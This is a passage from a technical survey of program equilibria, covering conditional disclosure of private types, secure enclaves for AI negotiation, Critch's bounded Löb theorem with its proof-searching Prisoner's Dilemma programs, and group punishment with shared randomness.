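If both players use this program, the simulations stop at the first level where that level's number and the next one are both below ε. Such a pair is certain to occur eventually. At that level, each disclosure routine discloses without simulating anything, and each action routine needs only a disclosure from the next level down, which is also given without simulation. The simulations run by the programs one level up therefore return disclosure and cooperation, and those programs do the same. This repeats at each level back to the real game, where both players disclose and play the agreed actions with certainty.

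A designer can still gain a little by deviating, because the other program sometimes cooperates outright. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the gain is at most

δ = *ū*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1),

where *ū* is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. The programs therefore form an approximate Bayesian equilibrium, in which no type of any player can gain more than δ on average by switching programs. The result covers any replacement program that finishes whenever the programs it simulates finish.

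If *ū* is 1, δ is about 0.23 for ε = 0.1 and 0.02 for ε = 0.01. The smaller ε requires far more computation, because the first suitable pair of numbers comes after 10,100 levels on average, compared with 110 for ε = 0.1. Most routines start two more, so the programs would have to store and reuse results instead of recomputing them. The program also occasionally punishes a partner that would have cooperated, because it cuts off a disclosure routine that needed to simulate something first.

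### If nobody can prove their type

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already studied conditional commitments between players who cannot verify one another's types. Equilibrium payoffs must then meet a third condition, incentive compatibility, which means no type would gain if the others treated it as a different type.

In the war example, this condition reduces what B can get from peace. Any arrangement that always keeps the peace must give a strong and a weak A the same average share, since otherwise the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. A strong A accepts nothing below 0.7, so B gets at most 0.3. That is no more than B would get from certain war and less than the 0.4 it averages by offering 0.3 and sometimes fighting. Verification lets B give 0.72 only to a strong A.

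The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem relies on the same condition, so commitments of Forges' kind cannot avoid its result, but conditional disclosure can. Two programs that verify both values can trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher. The buyer who bid 0.55 and the seller who asked 0.58, and so failed to trade, would then trade at 0.6.

Other work on agreements under private information makes different assumptions about what players can do:

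- Peters and Szentes (2012) allow contracts that disclose types, but only unconditionally. As DiGiovanni and Clifton explain, a player who punishes a deviation has then already given away their own type, so the contracts sustain fewer outcomes.
- Forges (2016), in *Cheap talk and commitment in Bayesian games*, lets players talk without proof before signing a contract, which they can still refuse after hearing what the others say.
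- *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* compares commitment with repetition. In a class of games where one punishment works against every type, the equilibria of the infinitely repeated game give the same payoffs as equilibria in which players reveal their types completely. Cooperative agreements in the one-shot game can achieve all these payoffs, but repetition cannot achieve everything that the agreements can.

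### When information comes out by itself

A classic argument suggests that disclosure needs no conditions. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces it to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose a used car is worth 9, 6 or 3, with equal probability, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If no owner shows an inspection report, every car sells for 6. The owner of a car worth 9 therefore shows the report. Cars without reports are now worth 4.5 on average, so the owner of a car worth 6 shows one too. Buyers then conclude that any car without a report is worth 3. Economists call this unravelling.

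Unravelling can fail if disclosure is costly, if buyers are naive, or if they can't be sure that the owner has a report to show. It also requires that, in any group of types that stay silent, at least one would strictly gain by revealing itself. Ali and colleagues show that this requirement often fails. If a customer proves to a monopolist that a product is worth 0.7 to them, the monopolist charges 0.7 and the customer gains nothing. For a broad class of such games, they prove that equilibria range from full disclosure to none.

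The war example belongs with these cases even if the inspectors learn only A's strength. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, argues that a strong A would then prefer to disclose. But B would respond by offering 0.7, which is what A gets by fighting, so A gains nothing by disclosing. Peace through disclosure and silence followed by war are both equilibria. If the two sides instead split the savings from peace equally, a strong A would get 0.8 by disclosing, and the usual argument would apply.

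A player may be able to disclose the harmless part of its secret without revealing the harmful part. If A can prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it doesn't need a program that sets conditions on disclosure. The earlier paper shows more generally that unconditional disclosure is enough if the payoffs are incentive compatible with respect to whatever remains secret after unravelling.

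It also gives an example in which players still fight even though they can disclose any part of their information. A village's warriors are camped somewhere on a square mountain, and the village lies along two of the mountain's sides. The warriors' strength, from 0 to 1, equals their distance from the nearer of those sides, so proving their strength also reveals how close to the village they are camped. An enemy wants to land paratroopers close to the warriors, while the village wants the paratroopers to land as far from its houses as possible. In the paper's equilibrium, the village discloses only if the warriors' strength is above about 0.38. In the other 62% of cases, it stays silent and fights, although in some of these cases both sides would prefer a deal.

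Secrecy can be wasteful even when nobody has a weak point to hide. In another example from the paper, two firms bid for a contract, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay what they bid. Each firm's private valuation *s* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation and each bids *s*²/2, for an average payoff of *s*²/2. Firms with valuations of 0.8 and 0.6 would bid 0.32 and 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can bid almost nothing and the other can bid zero, which nearly doubles each firm's average payoff. Without verification this would fail, because the firm with the lower valuation would claim to have the higher one.

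### Proof, leaks and enforcement

Reading a program does not verify facts outside it. B's program can check what A's program will do with the number 0.8, but not whether A's army wins 80% of its wars. The folk theorem assumes there is a separate way to prove such facts, for example through inspectors.

Even genuine evidence may mislead if its owner chooses which parts to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and show only some of the results. If selective disclosure would be tempting and the receiver is sufficiently uncertain how many more experiments the sender can run, the sender does worse than if they could commit to showing everything. B would have the same reason to be suspicious if a strong A showed its best military exercise. Having to prove what they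 say may help or hurt a speaker. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that every equilibrium with provable statements may be better for the speaker than every equilibrium with unverified talk, or the reverse.

Another difficulty is that the program's text may contain the type. If A's code includes the line "strength = 0.8", B's program learns it before A's program has set any conditions. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for the strategy from the private data, so that the other side can read only the strategy. That may be impossible for a neural network without clearly separated parts. (Duclaux and colleagues model programs that see only part of each other, but their players have no private types.)

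DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest using a secure box. Each AI system puts a copy of itself in the box, where the copies can read each other completely but can't act on the outside world. They report only what the two devices decide to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar idea for inventors. An inventor has to explain an idea to an investor, who can then use it without paying, so the inventor says nothing. The paper proposes that both sides send programs into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to be unreadable even to its owner. The inventor's program explains the idea in full. If the programs agree on a price, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.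 In the paper's model, the programs split the gain from trade equally, so an invention worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it sells for 0.7.

This hardware is not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, *k* of whom would have to collude to steal it. If each colluding provider has a probability *p* of exposing the theft, and exposure brings a penalty *C*, theft doesn't pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

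*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *k* = 3 and *p* = ½, the limit is 21 times the penalty. (The inequality printed just before this formula uses different probabilities, and the formula doesn't follow from it.) An inventor whose secret is worth more than that can still disclose part of it, up to the limit.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses such deletion as a commitment to forget. People can't make this commitment credibly, and neither can a program that might have a hidden copy. Secure hardware is meant to rule out such copies, but researchers have extracted secrets from it by observing its timing and memory access patterns. Schlegel and Sun add that the unravelling argument assumes nobody can take back a disclosure, so reliable deletion may change what players choose to disclose.

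The programs also have to recognise when the protection is real. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to negotiate the sale of an invention and scored how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. The secure hardware was imaginary, and the models only read claims and test results about it:

| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure environment | 0.30 |
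| Secure environment, no proof | 0.45 |
| Secure environment, proof valid | 0.47 |
| Secure environment, proof failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed proof than after an unproved claim. A valid proof made seven disclose more and three disclose less. The average increase was small, but the models differed widely. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate under a promise of deletion formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that couldn't. Bottazzi and Park suspect the models didn't recognise that they were protected.

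## Why do some trusting programs defect and some wary ones cooperate?

A program that searches for a proof of what its opponent will do may not find one, so its designer must decide in advance whether it will then cooperate or defect. Critch and colleagues compared the two choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Two programs and a guess

CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Its designer sets a limit *k* on the length of the proofs it considers, counted in characters:

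```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's code:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)
    if there is such a proof: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

DUPOC does the reverse:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)
    if there is such a proof: cooperate
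    otherwise: defect
```

CUPOD's choice can depend on its limit on proof length. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0, because the proof of defection doesn't fit into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, then CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, just as DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CUPOD seems nicer, and many readers of the paper expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC.

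Two DUPOCs cooperate if their limits are large enough. What do two CUPODs do if *k* is very large, say a trillion?

At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would find nothing and the program would defect. The few who predicted cooperation gave invalid reasons, such as that it would be better for the programs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had all guessed wrong too.

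Two CUPODs, by contrast, defect if *k* is large enough. With the payoffs used so far, the wary pair gets 2 each and the trusting pair gets 1 each.

### Why the regress argument fails

Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect, but a common argument wrongly predicts the opposite. It starts from the fact that each DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that the other will. A proof would therefore have to show that the first DUPOC proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever. According to the argument, no finite proof can contain all this, so both searches fail and both programs defect. By the same reasoning, two CUPODs would find no proof of defection and would cooperate.

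The regress is an obstacle for programs that simulate each other, because a simulation has to run through the other program's steps. A proof can skip those steps. It can establish that a search will succeed without repeating it, just as a mathematician can prove that a large number has a prime factor without finding one.

Two DUPOCs both cooperate if there is a proof of cooperation short enough for them to find, and both defect if there isn't. Whether such a proof exists is a fact of logic and doesn't depend on either program moving first. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that it does exist when the programs' limit on proof length is large enough, so both cooperate.

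### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Write ⊢ *p* if the proof system proves the statement *p*, and write □*p* for the statement that *p* has a proof. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

if ⊢ (□*p* → *p*), then ⊢ *p*.

By Löb's theorem, a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. For example, if it could prove "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5", it could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

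DUPOC and CUPOD need a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch supplied. Write □<sub>*k*</sub>*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose that for some number *k*<sub>1</sub> the system proves

⊢ for all *k* > *k*<sub>1</sub>, □<sub>*f*(*k*)</sub>*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*],

where *f* is a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. Then there is a threshold *k*<sub>2</sub> such that

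⊢ for all *k* > *k*<sub>2</sub>, *p*[*k*].

A statement is self-fulfilling if a short enough proof of it would make it true. If the system can prove that a statement is self-fulfilling, it can prove the statement itself once *k* is large enough.

The theorem applies to two DUPOCs as follows:

1. Let *p*[*k*] be the statement "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy".
2. Suppose *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters. DUPOC(*k*) checks every text of that length, so it finds the proof and cooperates.
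3. The statement is therefore self-fulfilling. The system can prove this for every *k* at once from the program's code, without knowing whether the short proof exists.
4. By the bounded theorem, with *f*(*k*) = *k*, the statement is true for every *k* above some threshold, so both copies cooperate.

For two CUPODs, the statement is "CUPOD(*k*) defects against its copy". A short proof of this statement would make CUPOD defect, so the statement is also self-fulfilling, and both copies defect.

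The argument depends only on what a program does when it finds a proof, so CUPOD's trusting fallback has no effect. When *k* is too small for the proof, the fallbacks decide the outcome, and the common guess is right. Two CUPODs that cooperate when *k* is low will therefore defect if their designers raise it far enough.

### How the theorem gets started

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. For two DUPOCs, and leaving out the length limits, it goes like this:

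1. Construct a sentence Ψ that reads "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." A sentence can refer to itself by much the same trick that lets Howard's copy-matching program contain its own instructions in quotation marks.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
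3. If there is a proof that both cooperate, the programs find it and cooperate. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ states, so this reasoning is a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate.

In the bounded version, the proof's length also matters. Combining a proof of "if *X* then *Y*" with a proof of *X* adds a fixed number of characters to their total length. Applying a general result to a particular *k* adds about as many characters as *k* has digits. Critch and colleagues assume that checking a proof inside the system lengthens it by at most a constant factor. This extra length grows much more slowly than *k*, so the whole proof fits within the limit once *k* is large enough.

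No one knows how large *k* must be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) poses this as a problem for mathematicians and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and finding the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

Search time is another obstacle. Critch and colleagues' sample code tries texts in alphabetical order, and its alphabet of 100 characters allows 10<sup>100</sup> texts of just 50 characters. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order. If the designers put the proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs find it in a fraction of a second.

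### Cooperation without copies

DUPOC would not gain by defecting once it has proved that its copy will cooperate, even though defecting against a cooperator gives 3 instead of 2. Critch imagines the two programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer can influence the other. Even then, a program that defected after finding the proof would have different code from DUPOC, so the other program would have found no proof of cooperation and defected too.

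DUPOC can cooperate with a program that isn't a copy of it. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. The limit on the proof's length is *k* plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ.

DUPOC must verify that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled for a proof within the limit. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write programs whose cooperation others can check.

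### Programs that reason about "if"

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whatever DUPOC itself does. A designer might prefer a conditional test. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it can prove, within *k* characters, that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Otherwise it defects. Oesterheld's note on compatible programs includes a program of this kind. No opponent can exploit CIMCIC, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its cooperation implies the opponent's.

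Two CIMCICs cooperate, as do CIMCIC and DUPOC, although two CIMCICs look like two people who each say "I will if you will" and then do nothing. With a few more lines, a short proof that both programs cooperate becomes a proof of the conditional statement, which makes CIMCIC cooperate. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make both programs cooperate, so the bounded theorem applies again, with *f*(*k*) = *k*/2 to leave room for the extra lines.

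DIMCID is meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that once *k* is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program. Critch and colleagues had already proved that it defects against its copy and against CUPOD, but their easy example, in which it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, is wrong.

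This is because in logic "if *A* then *B*" counts as true whenever *A* is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true whatever the opponent does. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore yield a proof of the statement it searches for, which would make it defect, so its defection is self-fulfilling.

CIMCIC avoids this trap because a sound system contains no proof that it defects. Such a proof would also establish CIMCIC's conditional statement, so CIMCIC would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false.

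### When cooperation is only probable

These results can also hold for programs that act probabilistically. Critch and colleagues define a probabilistic version, PDUPOC, with an extra setting *q*. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. If it finds none, it defects.

The statement "PDUPOC cooperates with its copy with probability at least *q*" is self-fulfilling, so for large *k* each copy does so. Each then defects with probability 1 − *q*, and the probability that at least one of them defects is at most 2(1 − *q*). They therefore both cooperate with probability at least

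1 − 2(1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1.

With *q* = 0.9, this is 80%. If the programs randomise independently, the probability is *q*², or 81%. One copy will sometimes cooperate while the other defects, so PDUPOC lacks DUPOC's complete protection against exploitation.

PDUPOC still needs a proof about its opponent's probabilities. Levine suggests that programs could instead use logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and revises them as more theorems become available. Before finding a proof, a program could then estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Levine doesn't work out how two such programs would play.

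### The wary program against the trusting one

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, but the proof checker they both use need not treat cooperation and defection symmetrically. A statement about cooperation might have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection, so one program's proof search could succeed where the other's fails.

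Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by building a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and two constants, one for each action. An extra axiom makes one constant 0 and the other 1 without fixing which is which. If we swap the constants throughout a proof, we get a proof of the swapped statement with the same number of symbols. The system also has to refer to programs so that the swap turns the term for DUPOC into the term for CUPOD.

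The outcome then follows in three steps:

1. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. After the exchange, this becomes a proof that DUPOC defects against CUPOD, which is what CUPOD looks for. Since the two proofs have the same length, either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. DUPOC would then have proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system.
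3. Both searches therefore fail. DUPOC falls back on defecting and CUPOD on cooperating.

DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. The results for copies hold only when *k* is above some unknown limit, but this one holds for every *k*. In a proof system without the symmetry, step 1 fails, and the argument no longer rules out mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

The table shows what happens when both programs have the same large limit, with Row's action first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

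| Row's program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against CUPOD | Against DUPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CUPOD** | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, D |
| **DUPOC** | C, C | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | D, D | Unknown | C, C |
| **DIMCID** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |

### Proving that a search has failed

The unknown entry is one of several cases where a program may have to prove that another program's search fails. Suppose a program searches for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that its opponent is CUPOD. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC the search fails, so the program cooperates. To prove that the program will cooperate, DUPOC must prove within *k* characters that a search with the same limit finds nothing.

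When a program's search for a proof fails, there may be no proof of that failure within the same length limit. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it defects against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. The search must therefore fail, and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and its search would have found that proof instead of failing.

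Duclaux and colleagues connect these cases to an older question in logic about how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its proofs of up to *n* symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know the answer is at least *n*<sup>ε</sup> for some ε above 0, but not whether about *n* symbols are enough. If DUPOC found the proof it needs in the example above, about *n* symbols would be enough. The outcomes of 9 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs depend on this question. Duclaux and colleagues assume by default that the programs don't find such proofs, then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption.

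### The ten open problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems in 2022. Duclaux and colleagues take up four of them:

| Problem | State after the 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself as a whole | Open |
| 2. Find when a population containing DUPOCs comes to reward verifiable cooperation | Open |
| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for the symmetric system: D, C |
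| 4. Get two DUPOCs to cooperate on an ordinary computer | Open |
| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to questions about proof length |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: D, D |
| 7. Extend the bounded theorem to the full logic of provability | Open |
| 8. Calculate the proof length that each program needs | Open |
| 9. Build PrudentBot with a length limit | Built |
| 10. Build a program that tries for several outcomes in order | Open |

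Problem 6 follows from the result on DIMCID. Since DIMCID always defects, no proof that it cooperates exists, so DUPOC defects too.

The outcome of problem 5 depends on two proof searches. If CIMCIC finds a proof of its conditional statement, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the outcome to these three possibilities, and showing that either search succeeds would also answer the question about consistency proofs.

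PrudentBot, from problem 9, cooperates only if it proves both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. It therefore exploits programs that cooperate with everyone. The original version had no limit on proof length and could do the second check in a stronger proof system. The bounded version has only proofs of up to *k* characters, and whether it cooperates with its own copy depends on the same question about proof length. Under the default assumption, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other.

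### Proofs checked by computer

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a proof language with a core program that checks every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. The proofs use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the project uses has to check only ten basic definitions, such as that of a proof's length.

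About 96,000 lines prove a single fact, that the system can check its own proofs with checks of limited length. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the length of a check grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

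Lean checks what the programs would do without running them, because the searches would take far too long. The results apply only to the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues define, whereas Critch and colleagues' theorems about copies cover any system that meets their efficiency conditions.

### Eight programs in competition

To see which programs would spread, Duclaux and colleagues put CUPOD and DUPOC in a library with six others:

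- CooperateBot, which always cooperates;
- DefectBot, which always defects;
- TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot;
- DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot;
- OBot, which cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot;
- EBot, which defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors the opponent's own play.

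In simulations of 1,000 populations with random starting shares of each program, programs that earned more than the average became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC survived in all of them and CUPOD in none. With the opposite assumption about proof length, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation.

These simulations are relevant to problem 2 but don't solve it, because the outcome depends on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

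### Do institutions search for proofs?

Critch and colleagues see a danger for institutions that behave like CUPOD. Suppose two countries each keep their border open unless they are sure the other will close its own. This policy may work only because neither country understands the other well enough to make a confident prediction. If they give each other access to their records, each may conclude that the other will close its border and therefore close its own, making both predictions true.

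Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that will reveal their inner workings, deliberately or not, to consider first replacing CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones. Each country would then have a policy of opening its border once it is sure the other will do the same.

They also sketch a "cooperative affidavit" for institutions that have adopted such rules. Representatives of each side inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and both sides sign a prediction that they will both cooperate, with the findings attached. Members of each institution read it, see that the other institution cooperates when it expects cooperation, and conclude that the prediction is correct. Unlike a contract, the affidavit adds no penalties, so it works only if both institutions have these policies.

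The affidavit resembles the proof that problem 1 asks for, in which the whole proof refers to itself:

1. This is a proof that both sides will cooperate.
2. So there is a proof that both sides will cooperate.
3. If there is such a proof, both sides will cooperate.
4. So both sides will cooperate.

In the forum post *Open technical problem*, Critch explains that people are used to documents that refer to themselves but find sentences like Ψ strange. Löb's theorem lets one construct a proof that refers to itself. The challenge is to prove Löb's theorem with such a proof, without relying on a sentence like Ψ. Until someone does, the affidavit is supported by an analogy but not by a proof with the same structure.

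DUPOC and CUPOD also differ from people in that they check every text up to their length limit, so they find any short proof that exists. People have to think of an argument before it can affect them. Two CUPOD-like institutions might read each other's records for years and go on cooperating because nobody has made the circular argument for defection. DUPOC-like institutions might fail to cooperate because nobody has made the corresponding argument for cooperation, although drafting an affidavit would help.

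Critch and colleagues argue that their results don't depend specifically on formal logic. A reasoner needs a language that can express numbers and computations, a way of deriving beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to reason about those derivations and the resources they use. The researchers regard these as features of general intelligence because adding them to a reasoner that lacks them makes it more powerful. They accept that a reasoner without them may not behave as the theorems predict.

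*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) is more sceptical. The logic behind Critch's programs includes Löb's theorem but gives up the general principle that a reasoner's beliefs are all true. A reasoner that accepted both would believe everything. The paper concludes that this logic doesn't describe anyone like a rational human dealing with the outside world. It proposes other logics for such reasoners, but leaves open whether programs built on them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

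Evidence from real institutions is also hard to interpret. Critch and colleagues cite research on currency crises, debt crises and teachers' expectations, in which a widely held prediction may have caused the predicted outcome. But they quote Paul Krugman's warning that it is very difficult to distinguish a currency crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable.

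Institutions are also much less transparent than programs. Levine notes that people can only partly read one another's intentions, through things like tone of voice and facial expression, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments credible. Critch and colleagues reply that ordinary game theory already requires considerable mutual understanding, because players need a reason to expect each other to play a particular equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. If talks or inspections can provide that reason, the players could often use those talks or inspections to adopt DUPOC-like policies and show each other the policies instead.

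## What changes with three or more programs?

When one of two programs breaks an agreement, it is clear who broke it and who should respond. In a larger group, the remaining programs have to identify the same violator and act together. Two designers can also break the agreement jointly.

### The folk theorem for groups

Tennenholtz's folk theorem about the payoffs that program equilibria can sustain holds for any number of players *n*. A player's minmax payoff is then the lowest payoff the other *n* − 1 players can hold them to by randomising independently of one another.

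The common text in his proof lists *n*² strategies, one for each player's part in the agreed outcome and *n* − 1 for punishing each of the *n* possible deviators. Each program is given its own player's number and compares the other texts with its own, starting with player 1's. At the first mismatch, it stops and plays its part in punishing that player. Since the programs check in the same order, they all punish the same player even if several texts have changed, though the proof only covers a single deviator.

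Everyone who hasn't deviated takes part in the punishment, and the theorem doesn't limit how much payoff they lose by doing so. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which some punishers lose much more than others. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other.

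| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players 2 and 3 cooperate, player 1 does nothing** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Player 2 defects, nobody punishes** | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| **Player 2 defects, player 1 takes 3 from player 2, player 3 defects** | 0 | 5 | 11 |

The punishment deters player 2, who gets 5 instead of 6. It needs both punishers, because either one alone would leave player 2 with 8. But player 1 has done nothing wrong and ends up with 0, while player 3 gains 5. The same thing happens if player 2's designer just types an extra space, because the other two programs punish player 2, and player 2's own program finds that player 1's text doesn't match and defects.

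### Punishing with a shared coin

A group can often punish harder if its members coordinate their random choices. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose H or T, and player 3 chooses A or B. Player 3 loses 1 if it plays A and the others both play H, or if it plays B and the others both play T. Otherwise it gets 0.

If player 1 plays H with probability *p* and player 2 does so with probability *q*, then player 3 loses *pq* on average by playing A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) by playing B. Player 3 chooses the action with the smaller expected loss. The product of the two losses is at most 1⁄16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. The punishers reach ¼ by each tossing a fair coin, so player 3's minmax payoff is −¼.

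Now suppose players 1 and 2 toss a single coin that player 3 can't see, and both play H on heads and T on tails. Player 3 then loses ½ on average, whether it plays A or B. *Dicey Games* (2026) studies the same problem as a contest between a team and a "Devil". Three teammates who must all match succeed only ⅛ of the time with separate coins, but half the time with a shared hidden coin. The advantage of a shared coin grows with the size of the group.

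A harsher punishment also lets the group impose worse terms. Suppose player 3 loses an average of 0.4 under an agreement. If the punishers toss separate coins, player 3's designer can do better by submitting a different program, which can limit the loss to ¼. If the punishers share a hidden coin, switching programs raises the loss to ½, so the designer is better off accepting the agreement.

Visible source code makes it hard to keep the coin hidden. The outcome depends on who can see what:

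| | Player 3's average |
|---|---|
| **Punishers share a coin that player 3 can't see** | −½ |
| **Punishers toss separate coins that player 3 can't see** | −¼ |
| **Player 3 sees the coins before acting** | 0 |
| **Punishers learn player 3's fixed probabilities before acting** | −½ or less |

In the last case the punishers don't need a coin. They both play H if player 3 is at least as likely to play A as B, and both play T otherwise. But they must predict what player 3's program will do. A program that only compares texts can't predict this, because player 3's designer can write the same strategy in an unfamiliar way.

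If the punishers' designers write random numbers into the programs, player 3's program can read them, and the punishment fails completely. Kalai and colleagues say that their folk theorem extends to *n* players with correlated punishment, because the punishers can jointly control a lottery over their actions. The extension relies on their rule that no device can react to certain choices the others made in advance. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer draws the actions after the programs return their probabilities, so player 3's minmax payoff is −¼. Cooper and colleagues give the programs shared random numbers, but the deviator's program receives them too, so the theorem also uses the minmax payoff for independent punishers.

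Secrecy may not have to be perfect. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) finds that punishers in repeated games can use pseudorandom numbers to hold a player with limited computing power almost to the payoff they could force with a hidden coin. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* finds that punishers can also correlate against a player who remembers only a limited number of rounds, to an extent at most proportional to their memory divided by that player's. In a program game, the punishers would still need a secret that doesn't appear in their code.

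### Why simulation gets harder

Comparing program texts makes it easy to identify a deviator, but it treats harmless differences as deviations. For two players, Oesterheld's simulating program avoids this problem. It cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move.

With three players, the obvious extension is to simulate both opponents. But each simulation may then start two more. Let *f* be the probability that the process ever finishes. Either the program cooperates outright or both of its simulations must finish, so

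*f* = ε + (1 − ε)*f*².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that *f* can't exceed the second when ε is below ½, so with ε = 0.1 the programs finish only one time in nine.

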